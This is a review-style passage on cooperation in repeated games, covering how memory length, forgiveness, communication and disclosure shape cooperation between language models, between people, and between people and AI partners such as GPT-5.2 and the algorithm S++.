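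Language models show a similar jump. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 3% of rounds when it saw no history and in every round when it saw only the previous round. The six other models cooperated in 36 to 82% of rounds when they saw no history and in at least 99% when they saw only the previous round.

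### How a mistake persists

Memory also prolongs the effects of mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Each remembers only the last round, but that round always contains a defection for one of them to copy.

A second mistake can restore cooperation or turn the alternation into mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, for an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Rarer mistakes delay the decline to this average but don't prevent it.

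Two players can avoid this by forgiving some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and it also cooperates after a defection with some probability g. If g is too high, though, a partner can exploit it. Suppose the game is very long and the partner defects once before returning to cooperation. The defection gains 2 points. In the next round, the generous player forgives with probability g, so the defector earns 3g on average instead of 3. Defecting does not pay as long as

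3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

Permanent defection would earn 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g per round, which exceeds 3 only if g is above one half. The occasional defector is therefore the greater threat, and a player can safely forgive at most one defection in three. For other payoffs, the limit on forgiveness is g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). In the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, the limit is 1 − c/b. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) gives the same value for generous tit-for-tat.

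Players can safely forgive less often in shorter games, because the game may end before a defection is punished. The expected loss from punishment shrinks to 3δ(1 − g), so the limit on g becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is 26% at δ = 0.9, 17% at δ = 0.8 and zero at δ = 2/3. If both players forgive with probability g, a mistake leads to an average of 1/g rounds in which one side defects, provided the game lasts long enough. That average is three rounds when g is one third. At δ = 0.8, it is six rounds even with the highest safe g, while the average game lasts only five.

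### Why extra memory may earn nothing

According to Schmid and colleagues, Press and Dyson argued in 2012 that remembering more than the last round brings no advantage against a partner whose fixed strategy depends only on that round. For example, if a player with a long memory repeats the pattern cooperate, cooperate, cooperate, defect against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat answers each defection with one of its own. The player therefore earns 0, 3, 3 and 5 points over each four-round cycle, an average of 2.75 per round.

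A player who remembers only the last round cannot count to three, but can toss a coin after mutual cooperation to decide whether to defect, and always cooperate after a round in which only one side defected. Each cycle again has two rounds of mutual cooperation on average, and the player again earns 2.75 per round. Tit-for-tat plays by the same rule against both opponents. More generally, a player with a short memory can earn as much as one with a longer memory by matching how often that player makes each move after each outcome.

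This argument depends on the partner's strategy staying the same. A longer record can help a player identify an unknown strategy and notice when it changes. A person who is still learning how to deal with an AI does not have a fixed strategy, so Press and Dyson's result does not rule out an advantage for an AI with a longer memory.

### When longer memory helps cooperation evolve

Evolutionary models start with a population of players and let the strategies that earn more spread, so the partner's strategy is not fixed. Schmid and colleagues report that in most earlier models all players had memories of the same length, and cooperation evolved more easily when those memories were longer. In models where memory evolves alongside behaviour, longer memories evolve more easily when few individuals play each game. They then make more cooperative strategies available that rivals cannot easily displace.

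This is compatible with Press and Dyson's result, because a strategy that also meets copies of itself can spread without gaining an advantage over any particular partner. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a mistake, unlike two tit-for-tat players, but each has to remember both players' last moves instead of only the partner's.

Schmid and colleagues themselves simulated pairs with unequal memory. Their "memory-one" players can use both sides' last moves, "reactive" players can use only the partner's last move, and "unconditional" players remember nothing. Cooperation costs c and gives the partner 1 point. At each step, one of the two players tries a random strategy from those its memory allows, and adopts it with probability

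1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

Here π is the old strategy's payoff, π′ is the new strategy's payoff, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. With β = 100, a new strategy that earns 0.01 more than the old one has a 73% chance of being adopted. The table shows the row player's average payoff for β = 100 and c = 0.5.

| | Memory-one partner | Reactive partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory-one** | 0.135 | 0.091 |
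| **Reactive** | 0.142 | 0.114 |

These four payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more with the shorter memory, whichever memory the partner has, but two players with the longer memory earn more than two with the shorter one. When a player gives up less by cooperating (c = 0.2), a player with the longer memory earns more against a memory-one partner (0.478 compared with 0.402) and slightly less against a reactive one (0.377 compared with 0.382). The longer memory then benefits a player only if the partner has it too.

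Schmid and colleagues attribute the advantage of shorter memory to the smaller number of strategies a player has to search, which lets the player find defecting strategies sooner. Longer memory is a handicap here because players learn by blind trial and error, so it might not hold back a person who reasons about the game, or an AI that has finished training before it meets anyone. The ranking also depends on β, which sets how strongly payoffs influence learning. Players with no memory do best when that influence is weak, and memory-one players do best only when it is strong and cooperating reduces their own payoff very little.

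Players can also remember payoffs instead of moves. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* found systematically more cooperation when players had a perfect memory of their past payoffs, especially if cooperation brought large benefits. An AI with a perfect transcript of the moves could therefore still learn poorly if it judged its strategies by only the latest payoffs.

### What people do with two rounds or four

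In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when people could see two previous rounds. It was significantly lower when they could see none or four. Showing more than two rounds therefore reduced cooperation, at least within this narrow range.

Ma and colleagues found two opposing effects of more memory. A longer record of unbroken cooperation made people less likely to betray their partner. But people reacted more strongly to past defections than to past cooperation. After a history of nothing but defection, they were less likely to try cooperating again if they could see two or more past rounds than if they could see only one.

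The researchers put both effects into a formula for how often a player cooperates with another of the same type:

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

L is the number of rounds shown, n is the number in which the partner cooperated, and the fitted values are α = 0.0969 and σ = 0.3001. In the formula, a longer record raises the cooperation rate if the partner always cooperated, from 91% with two rounds to 99% with four, but lowers it if the record is mixed, from 80% to 76% when the partner cooperated half the time. The formula fits the experiment well, but Ma and colleagues chose α and σ to match the same cooperation rates, so the close fit is not an independent test.

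This experiment supports a modest effect of seeing more past moves, but it did not test what happens when people have too much to remember. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that an "excessively long memory" overwhelms people and makes them hold grudges, but the longest history was four rounds, and people could read it on the screen. Ma and colleagues put working memory capacity at about four to seven items, so even that history should not have exceeded it. Cooperation in the group shown four rounds also rose above 50% by the end.

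Schmid and colleagues describe other experiments, in which researchers made remembering harder by giving people a memorisation task during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These players used simpler strategies and did worse than players without the task. Being able to remember more may therefore help people, even if a longer record of defections makes them less forgiving.

### Language models with up to 80 rounds of history

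Liu and colleagues tested much longer histories, but only with language models. In each game, two or three copies of one of seven open-weight models played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to aim for the highest total payoff in the long run. The prompt also included the moves and payoffs of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The models had to explain their reasoning before each move, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

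The four games all tempt players to act against the common interest:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 300, 200, 100 and 0. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 and δ* is 0.67, so the rewards strongly favour cooperation at δ = 0.99.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. All earn 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but each contributor gets back only half of their own point.
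- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection pays 4 each. One player gets 20 for defecting on a cooperator, but the other gets only 6 for doing the same.

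The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with two rounds of history, then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 / 100 | 74 / 53 | 70 / 35 | 51 / 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 / 21 | 44 / 5 | 42 / 3 | 29 / 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 / 100 | 75 / 4 | 93 / 13 | 93 / 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 51 / 7 |
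| Llama 4 Scout | 100 / 100 | 83 / 46 | 99 / 100 | 45 / 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 / 85 | 75 / 50 | 25 / 17 | 38 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 89 / 8 | 98 / 98 |

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they call the memory curse. As the history grew from two rounds to 80, the drop ranged from 3 percentage points for Mistral to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the Trust Game. They class the other ten combinations as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more, although Qwen dipped to 90% in the Trust Game with ten rounds of history.

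In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined with longer histories in only two of the seven models. The other five almost always cooperated, whether the history covered one round or 80, so a longer history only added more cooperation. Their results cannot show how these models would respond to a defection 50 rounds earlier.

Some averages also combine runs that went very differently. With 40 rounds of history in the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three runs. One run of nearly full cooperation and two of almost none would produce those numbers. Small differences early in a game may determine whether a pair ends up cooperating.

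### What causes the decline

Language models might simply handle long prompts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the Trust Game history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table compares cooperation in this "sanitised" version with cooperation in the two ordinary versions.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
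|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

Models cooperated more with a long history of cooperation than with a history of only two rounds, so length was not the main problem. When the history contained 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, no model cooperated more than 32% of the time. Real defections stay in the prompt for many rounds and make new defections more likely, and these are then added to the history too. But the test does not show whether the models used the history to judge their partner or just continued the pattern in the text.

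Liu and colleagues also counted words in more than 378,000 written explanations. With longer histories, words about risk and betrayal stayed about as frequent, while words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer. GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer trust and mutual-benefit words with 80 rounds of history than with two. Explanations from the immune combinations contained a larger share of forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation". This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the opposing list included "pattern" and "consistently", which anyone summarising 80 rounds would probably use. A model that is about to cooperate will also tend to write more about cooperation, whatever the reason for its choice.

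To test whether forward-looking reasoning itself affects cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral on 1,751 forward-looking explanations from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, none of which were included in the training. The researchers did not select explanations by the move that followed, but 98% of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate in general. A player who always cooperates is easy to exploit, and games between copies of the same cooperative model cannot reveal this weakness.

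In a final test, the models gave only their moves, without any reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the Trust Game, compared with 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues highlight the game with the largest difference for each model. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. Gemma's cooperation in the Public Goods Game fell from 53% with reasoning to zero without it.

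Cooperation without reasoning is also not necessarily reciprocity. Five of the models cooperated in at least 99.9% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when they gave only their moves and saw no history, so they could not have been responding to a partner's past behaviour.

Every player in these experiments was a language model, nearly always paired with a copy of itself. If a model tends to answer old defections with new ones, its copy does too, and they reinforce each other. A person might interrupt this cycle by forgiving, or worsen it by exploiting the model's forgiveness. The size of the decline in these games is therefore a poor guide to how far cooperation would fall between a model and a person.

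### Using the record to infer intentions

A player can also use past moves to work out what kind of partner made them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated player that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer what others want and believe. The player values each outcome as

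own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is its estimate of the probability that the partner is a Reciprocator too. Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, can pay 1 point to give Alice 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3b to him, so he gives if b is above one third.

Before they play, Bob puts the chance that Alice is a Reciprocator at 50%, the chance that she is selfish at 25%, and the chance that she is an unconditional altruist at 25%. He also assumes that anyone takes the wrong action 5% of the time. If Alice keeps her point at the first opportunity, a selfish player would have done so 95% of the time and the other two types only 5%. Bob's estimate that she is a Reciprocator falls to

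(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 9%

and he stops giving. If Alice instead gives twice and then keeps her point, the estimate falls only from 67% to 66%. Bob treats the same act as a slip because the earlier rounds have almost ruled out that she is selfish. Tit-for-tat would retaliate in both cases, and generous tit-for-tat would forgive with the same probability in both.

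In simulated evolution, simple cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift broke down once players made mistakes more than 10% of the time. The Reciprocator still outcompeted all its rivals when mistakes were two to three times as common. A long record helped because each move added evidence about the partner, including evidence that a defection had been an accident.

Inferring a partner's type is easier in the simulation than with a real person, because the Reciprocator starts with a list of possible types that includes the true one. A person's motives may not match any type an AI was built to recognise, and may change during the game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the approach could help AI cooperate with people, but no people took part in their simulations.

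### When the AI remembers and the person forgets

An AI with a complete record of past rounds could be very unforgiving or very tolerant, depending on how it uses that record. Ma and colleagues classified 70 to 80% of their participants as conditional cooperators, who cooperate if their partner cooperated in more than half of the rounds they can see. Suppose an AI follows this rule, and a person defects ten times while trying out the system and then starts cooperating. If the AI sees only the last two rounds, it will cooperate after the person has cooperated twice, but if it sees every round, the person will have to cooperate 11 times first.

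With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each time the person cooperates while the AI defects, they earn 0 instead of the 1 point from mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, the chance that the game lasts another 11 rounds is only 31%, so it may end before the person benefits. A person who has forgotten the ten defections may also think the AI is punishing them for no reason, and give up.

An AI that infers intentions could use the same record to recognise that the person has changed. But the Reciprocator's method assumes that both players know they have seen the same events. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated players who meet only once but observe one another's games, selfish players took over when at least 7.5% of observations were wrong. Forgetting would similarly leave the AI and the person with different beliefs about what happened, although cooperation could fail at a quite different error rate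 in a repeated game.

Liu and colleagues tested unequal memory in pairs of language models. In the Trust Game, one copy of a model saw the last two rounds and the other saw the last 80. The table shows how often each kind of pair cooperated.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | One sees 2, the other 80 | Both see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 28% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 14% | 3% |
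| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 23% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 18% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 36% | 35% |

For all five models, pairs with unequal histories cooperated less than pairs with short histories and more than pairs with long ones. Within each of these unequal pairs, the copy with the longer history cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to memory, but in their reported results the copy with the short history was always Player 1. Since the two roles have different payoffs, part of the difference could come from the role.

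Results in the three-player Public Goods Game were less consistent. Liu and colleagues say that even one player with a long memory is enough to spread distrust through a group. GPT-OSS-20B's results fit this description, as its cooperation fell from 47% to 28% when one of the three players saw 80 rounds of history instead of two. But Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rose from 83% to 89% with one such player and 90% with two, then fell to 46% when all three had long histories.

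Anwar and Georgalos's experiment had the opposite imbalance, since only the people could remember earlier games. Every participant had this ability, so the results cannot show how much memory contributed to the rise in cooperation. A direct test would separately vary how many past rounds the AI and the person are shown. This is easy for the AI, but a person who plays the same partner throughout will remember some rounds that the screen does not show. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing anonymous partners, and an experimenter could do the same by having each person play several unlabelled copies of the AI in random order.

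## Do people and AI partners settle into cooperation?

People cooperate with GPT-5.2 most of the time if they can talk to it first. Anwar and Georgalos split their 234 participants into four groups, and each group played seven games. One group played the AI without chat. Another chatted with it for up to three minutes before each game, and a third chatted with it for up to two minutes before every round. The fourth group played other participants, with a 40-second chat before every round. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person, and those who chatted could write whatever they liked.

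| Partner and chat | People | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

The third column better measures how people treat an AI, because the last column also depends on what the partner does. On that measure, people who could chat every round cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human. The difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.051) and shrinks to 3 points in the last three games.

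The two groups that chatted with the AI also played at a different laboratory from the other two, in Lancaster rather than Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to make no difference, since both laboratories recruit similar students. A difference between the laboratories is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect of chat, but it could explain a gap of 8 points.

The March 2026 version of the paper concluded that people cooperate with AI without developing the trust they develop with one another, and reported fewer emotional and social messages in conversations with the AI. The October version drops this conclusion. It reports that 19% of people's messages to the AI had social or emotional content, compared with 9% of their messages to each other, a difference that was not statistically significant.

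### What one conversation supplies

Without chat, a person can find out how the AI responds to a defection only by defecting. GPT-5.2 explained this in the chat before a game, where 98% of its contributions stated a rule for the rounds ahead and about half stated tit-for-tat.

Chat raised cooperation from the first round of each game, before either side had made a move. In that round, 58% of people cooperated without chat and 92% did after one chat. Joint cooperation changed little as people played more games. Among those who chatted once per game, it was 79% in the first three games and 83% in the last three. Among those who chatted every round, it stayed at about 82%.

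People can also cooperate without discussing rules. When they chatted with each other, the typical contribution was two words long, only 3% stated a rule, and nobody mentioned punishment. They still cooperated in 76% of rounds. Perhaps they took it for granted that another person would retaliate.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only about half of their threats to punish. Their counts combine people and the AI, which made nearly all the threats. With chat every round, 558 contributions contained threats, and only about 14 of those came from people. The 50% figure is based on 108 threats whose target had just defected, so at least 94 of them were the AI's. The finding about threats therefore mainly describes GPT-5.2, as does the finding about conditional promises, which people also rarely made.

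Cooperation was still worthwhile against a partner who retaliated only half the time. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, a single defection gains 7 points. If the AI defects in the next round with probability 0.5, the person loses an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12 points. A player could forgive up to 71% of defections at these payoffs, by the formula for generous tit-for-tat, before an occasional defection became profitable for the other player.

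In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with an AI partner, chatting again before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point. In an experiment between people with the same payoffs and δ (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), it raised cooperation from 79% to 90%. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair cooperation, and that an AI that opens cooperatively leaves little to repair. Dvorak and Fehrler's players also had more misunderstandings to talk through, because moves were misreported 10% of the time.

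### Who defected first

Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games without chat, 27% with one chat and 32% with chat every round. The person defected first in 99.6%, 82% and 95% of these breakdowns, respectively. Without chat, the AI almost always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about 60% of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. This could reflect either grim trigger or tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat would also keep defecting if the person did, and most games were short.

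To estimate people's strategies, Anwar and Georgalos asked how well each of six candidate rules explained the moves they saw. The method assumes that a person follows one rule but makes the wrong move with some probability γ. If a rule matches a person's choice in k rounds out of n, the probability of seeing those choices under that rule is

(1 − γ)^k × γ^(n − k)

A computer then finds the mix of rules and the error rate that make everyone's choices most likely. The table gives the estimated percentage of people using each rule.

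| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Punish for two rounds | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |

Chat almost eliminated constant defection. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. If a person and an AI both cooperate for five rounds, the probability of the person's choices with γ = 0.1 is 0.9⁵, or 59%, under every rule in the table except constant defection. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish these rules, and such rounds made up 16% of the total in the two groups that chatted with the AI.

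A cooperative equilibrium also requires that neither side could earn more by switching strategies. Cooperation meets this condition for the person. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 150 points per game, one defection followed by cooperation is worth 133, and constant defection is worth 105. The people who always defected gave up about 30% of what they could have earned.

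Ignoring mistakes, tit-for-tat would earn the AI an average of 117 points against the estimated mix of strategies among people who had no chat, and constant defection would earn it 103. With one chat, the figures are 148 and 121. With chat every round, they are 145 and 148, so the AI would have lost nothing by defecting throughout. This last result depends on the estimate that 40% of people cooperated unconditionally, and it assumes that they would have kept cooperating with a partner who repeatedly broke its word, which seems unlikely.

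In this experiment, the two sides did not both learn to cooperate. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in roughly 90% or more of games in every group. Of the people who played against it, only those without chat changed their play much over the session.

### Models that start out cooperative

Many language models cooperate readily before a partner has given them a reason to. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares how people and models play with fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and 29% with shuffled ones, as the theory of reciprocity would predict. Most of the models cooperated at high rates whether or not they kept the same partner. Qwen, one of the open-weight models, cooperated in every round, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with shuffled ones. Phi cooperated in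 28% of rounds with a fixed partner, less often than people did, and in 50% with shuffled partners, more often than people did.

Whether a player cooperates at first is a poor guide to how it responds to a defection. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, tested GPT-4 in ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points each. GPT-4 then faced a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again, and it finished with 90 points to the scripted player's 10.

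GPT-4 was playing a game with a known length of ten rounds, so defecting was the better way to earn points. But mentioning in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes was enough to make GPT-4 cooperate again after a defection.

Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play people. In one version, they prompted the model to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. This led to more joint cooperation, and people more often believed that they were playing a human. The prompt applied from the beginning, so the improvement is not evidence that the model learned to cooperate from its partners. GPT-4's continued defection after a partner defects would not pass the test for two-sided adaptation either, since grim trigger, a fixed strategy, does the same.

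### An algorithm that changes its strategy during the game

An algorithm called S++ provides better evidence that a machine can adapt. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared it with 24 other algorithms across a wide range of two-player games and found that only S++ performed near the top on every measure. Many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate, if they ever do, but S++ usually learns quickly enough to play with people.

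S++ uses the game's payoffs to work out a set of strategies, which its designers call experts. Some offer a fair deal and punish a partner who refuses it, some try to exploit the partner, and others learn the best reply. For each expert, S++ calculates the highest payoff it could expect. It compares these figures with its aspiration level, α, which represents the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It picks an expert that could reach this level, follows it for m rounds, and then updates the aspiration level:

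α ← λ^m α + (1 − λ^m) R

R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration level changes. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and S++ starts with α = 3, the value of mutual cooperation. If λ = 0.99 and S++ averages 1 point over ten rounds, α drops to about 2.8. If it keeps averaging 1 point, α approaches 1, and even a strategy that leads to mutual defection becomes acceptable.

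This design can produce cooperation that was not there at the start. In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, two copies of S++ first tried to exploit each other. When that failed, both switched to fair, cooperative strategies. Each changed in response to the other, so this counts as two-sided adaptation, but no people were involved.

S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other, which was not very often. Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ needed a way to communicate, so they built a version called S#, which can send and respond to messages from a fixed list. S# can propose a plan, threaten punishment or comment on what just happened. Its messages reflect the expert it is following. When the partner proposes a plan, S# favours experts that fit the proposal.

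In the final study, 66 people played three kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or the algorithm S#, and many couldn't tell. When players could send messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# used more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and people used more praise, but participants rated both about equally useful to communicate with.

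Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Once a pair had established mutual cooperation, S# typically kept cooperating, whereas many people stopped and almost always earned less as a result. Many people also broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people would have done nearly as well together as two copies of S# if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises. Nine years later, GPT-5.2 played similarly to S#, and again the person was usually the first to defect.

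S# and people can adapt to each other, so we can't tell from a high rate of mutual cooperation how much each contributed. To measure that, researchers have to track changes inside the algorithm as well as people's choices.

### Evidence that both sides changed

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people recruited online played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds, without chat. About half played with the bot S++ and half with another person. In each group, the researchers told about half the people that their partner was a bot and the others that it was human, whether or not this was true. This design separates the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what people believed about it.

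People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the AI partner S++ and 41% with another person. The gap grew over time because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant. Since the researchers assigned partners at random, the difference must have come from how the partners played.

The aspiration level of the algorithm, S++, also changed. It started at 3 and fell over the game, and it fell further when people knew that they were playing a bot. The aspiration level depended only on the algorithm's payoffs, so people's knowledge could affect it only by changing how they played. People who knew that they faced a bot defected more, which lowered those payoffs. In simulated games between two copies of S++, aspiration levels stayed much higher.

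This experiment comes closer than the others to meeting the test for coevolution, because people's play depended on the algorithm, S++, whose internal state depended in turn on their play. It is unclear whether the change in S++ altered the person's best reply. It could have, because S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as its aspiration level falls, but that level is only indirect evidence of how a person should respond.

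As people defected, S++ adjusted to a lower payoff and became less likely to search for a better one. People's cooperation with S++ changed little over 50 rounds, so behaviour did settle, but at a rate below 50%, which is far from a cooperative equilibrium.

### Why people defect on cooperative machines

In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. This machine penalty was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, even after accounting for the partner's earlier moves, and it persisted to the end of the 50 rounds.

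According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people playing one-off games expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. This supports the explanation that people cooperate less with machines because they take advantage of the cooperation they expect, rather than because they expect machines to defect. If people mistakenly expected defection, experience with a cooperative machine should gradually correct the mistake.

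People in the group without chat also had good evidence that GPT-5.2 would open by cooperating, since it almost always did. They still opened by defecting 42% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos see this as consistent with people exploiting a benevolent machine, but defecting was a poor way to exploit GPT-5.2 because it retaliated.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who cooperated more with the bot S++ also tended to earn more points (a correlation of 0.58). Before the game, they told another 190 people that the data suggested they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference. Anyone who believed the advice and only wanted more points should have followed it, so these people either did not believe it or cared about something besides points.

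People may sometimes defect on a cooperative AI because they misjudge which choice earns more, rather than to exploit it or because of their attitudes to machines. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against a computer that they knew would use grim trigger, and no other person gained or lost from the result. Only 1 to 3% of participants followed the predictions of rational choice theory in every game, and only 3 to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. The computer's rule never changed, so only the people could adapt, and most did not fully do so.

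*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which an AI made decisions on behalf of people. Their partners became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew this, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was involved. Because a human still stood to lose, a lack of guilt about hurting a machine does not fully explain the drop in cooperation.

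### Communication, repetition or disclosure?

A smaller experiment held the partner constant and changed only what people believed about it. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Participants thought they were playing a human in one game, a rule-based AI in another and a language model in the third, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the partner's moves in all three. They cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and about 48% with each supposed AI. They also took longer to decide when they thought the partner was human.

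Men accounted for most of the difference, cooperating in 58% of rounds with the supposed human and 42% with the supposed rule-based AI. The study included only 15 men and 15 women, so a larger one would need to confirm this pattern. Each person also saw all three labels, which may have encouraged them to treat the partners differently. GPT-4 Turbo received the history of moves and could respond to it, but the reported measures cover people's behaviour and don't show whether the model also adapted.

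The next table compares these results with those of the other studies that included both kinds of partner.

| Study | Did people believe the partner was a machine? | Could they chat? | Cooperation with a machine, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | In about half the cases | No | About 10 points lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | In two games out of three | No | About 6 points lower |
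| Crandall and colleagues | They did not know | In some conditions | About the same |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Before every round | 8 points higher (p = 0.051) |

Repetition does not explain the disagreement, because the penalty lasted for 50 rounds in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment and also appears in games played only once. Repetition can still increase cooperation with a particular AI, as it did for Anwar and Georgalos's group without chat, but this does not mean that people come to treat the AI as they would a person.

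Disclosure explains more, because people cooperate less when they believe they are facing a machine, whether or not they are right. Crandall and colleagues avoided this penalty by hiding the partner's identity, so their results cannot show whether chat would help once people know they are playing a machine. But disclosure cannot be the full explanation, since Anwar and Georgalos's participants knew they were playing an AI and cooperated with it at least as much as with a human.

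This makes communication the most likely reason for the difference. According to Anwar and Georgalos, a 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues found that communication increased cooperation with language models even in one-shot games. Communication could reduce both proposed causes of the penalty, because the AI could tell a suspicious person what it will do and warn an opportunistic one that it will retaliate.

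But Anwar and Georgalos did not include a group of people who played each other without chat, so they cannot show that there was a penalty for chat to remove. Their only comparison is with Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment, in which people without chat cooperated with each other 26% of the time, compared with 49% for people playing GPT-5.2 without chat. The two rates are not comparable, because misreported moves made cooperation riskier in the earlier experiment. Taken at face value, they would suggest that people favour the AI even without chat. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that the rates are not comparable, but their conclusion describes the comparison as consistent with a machine penalty that communication removes.

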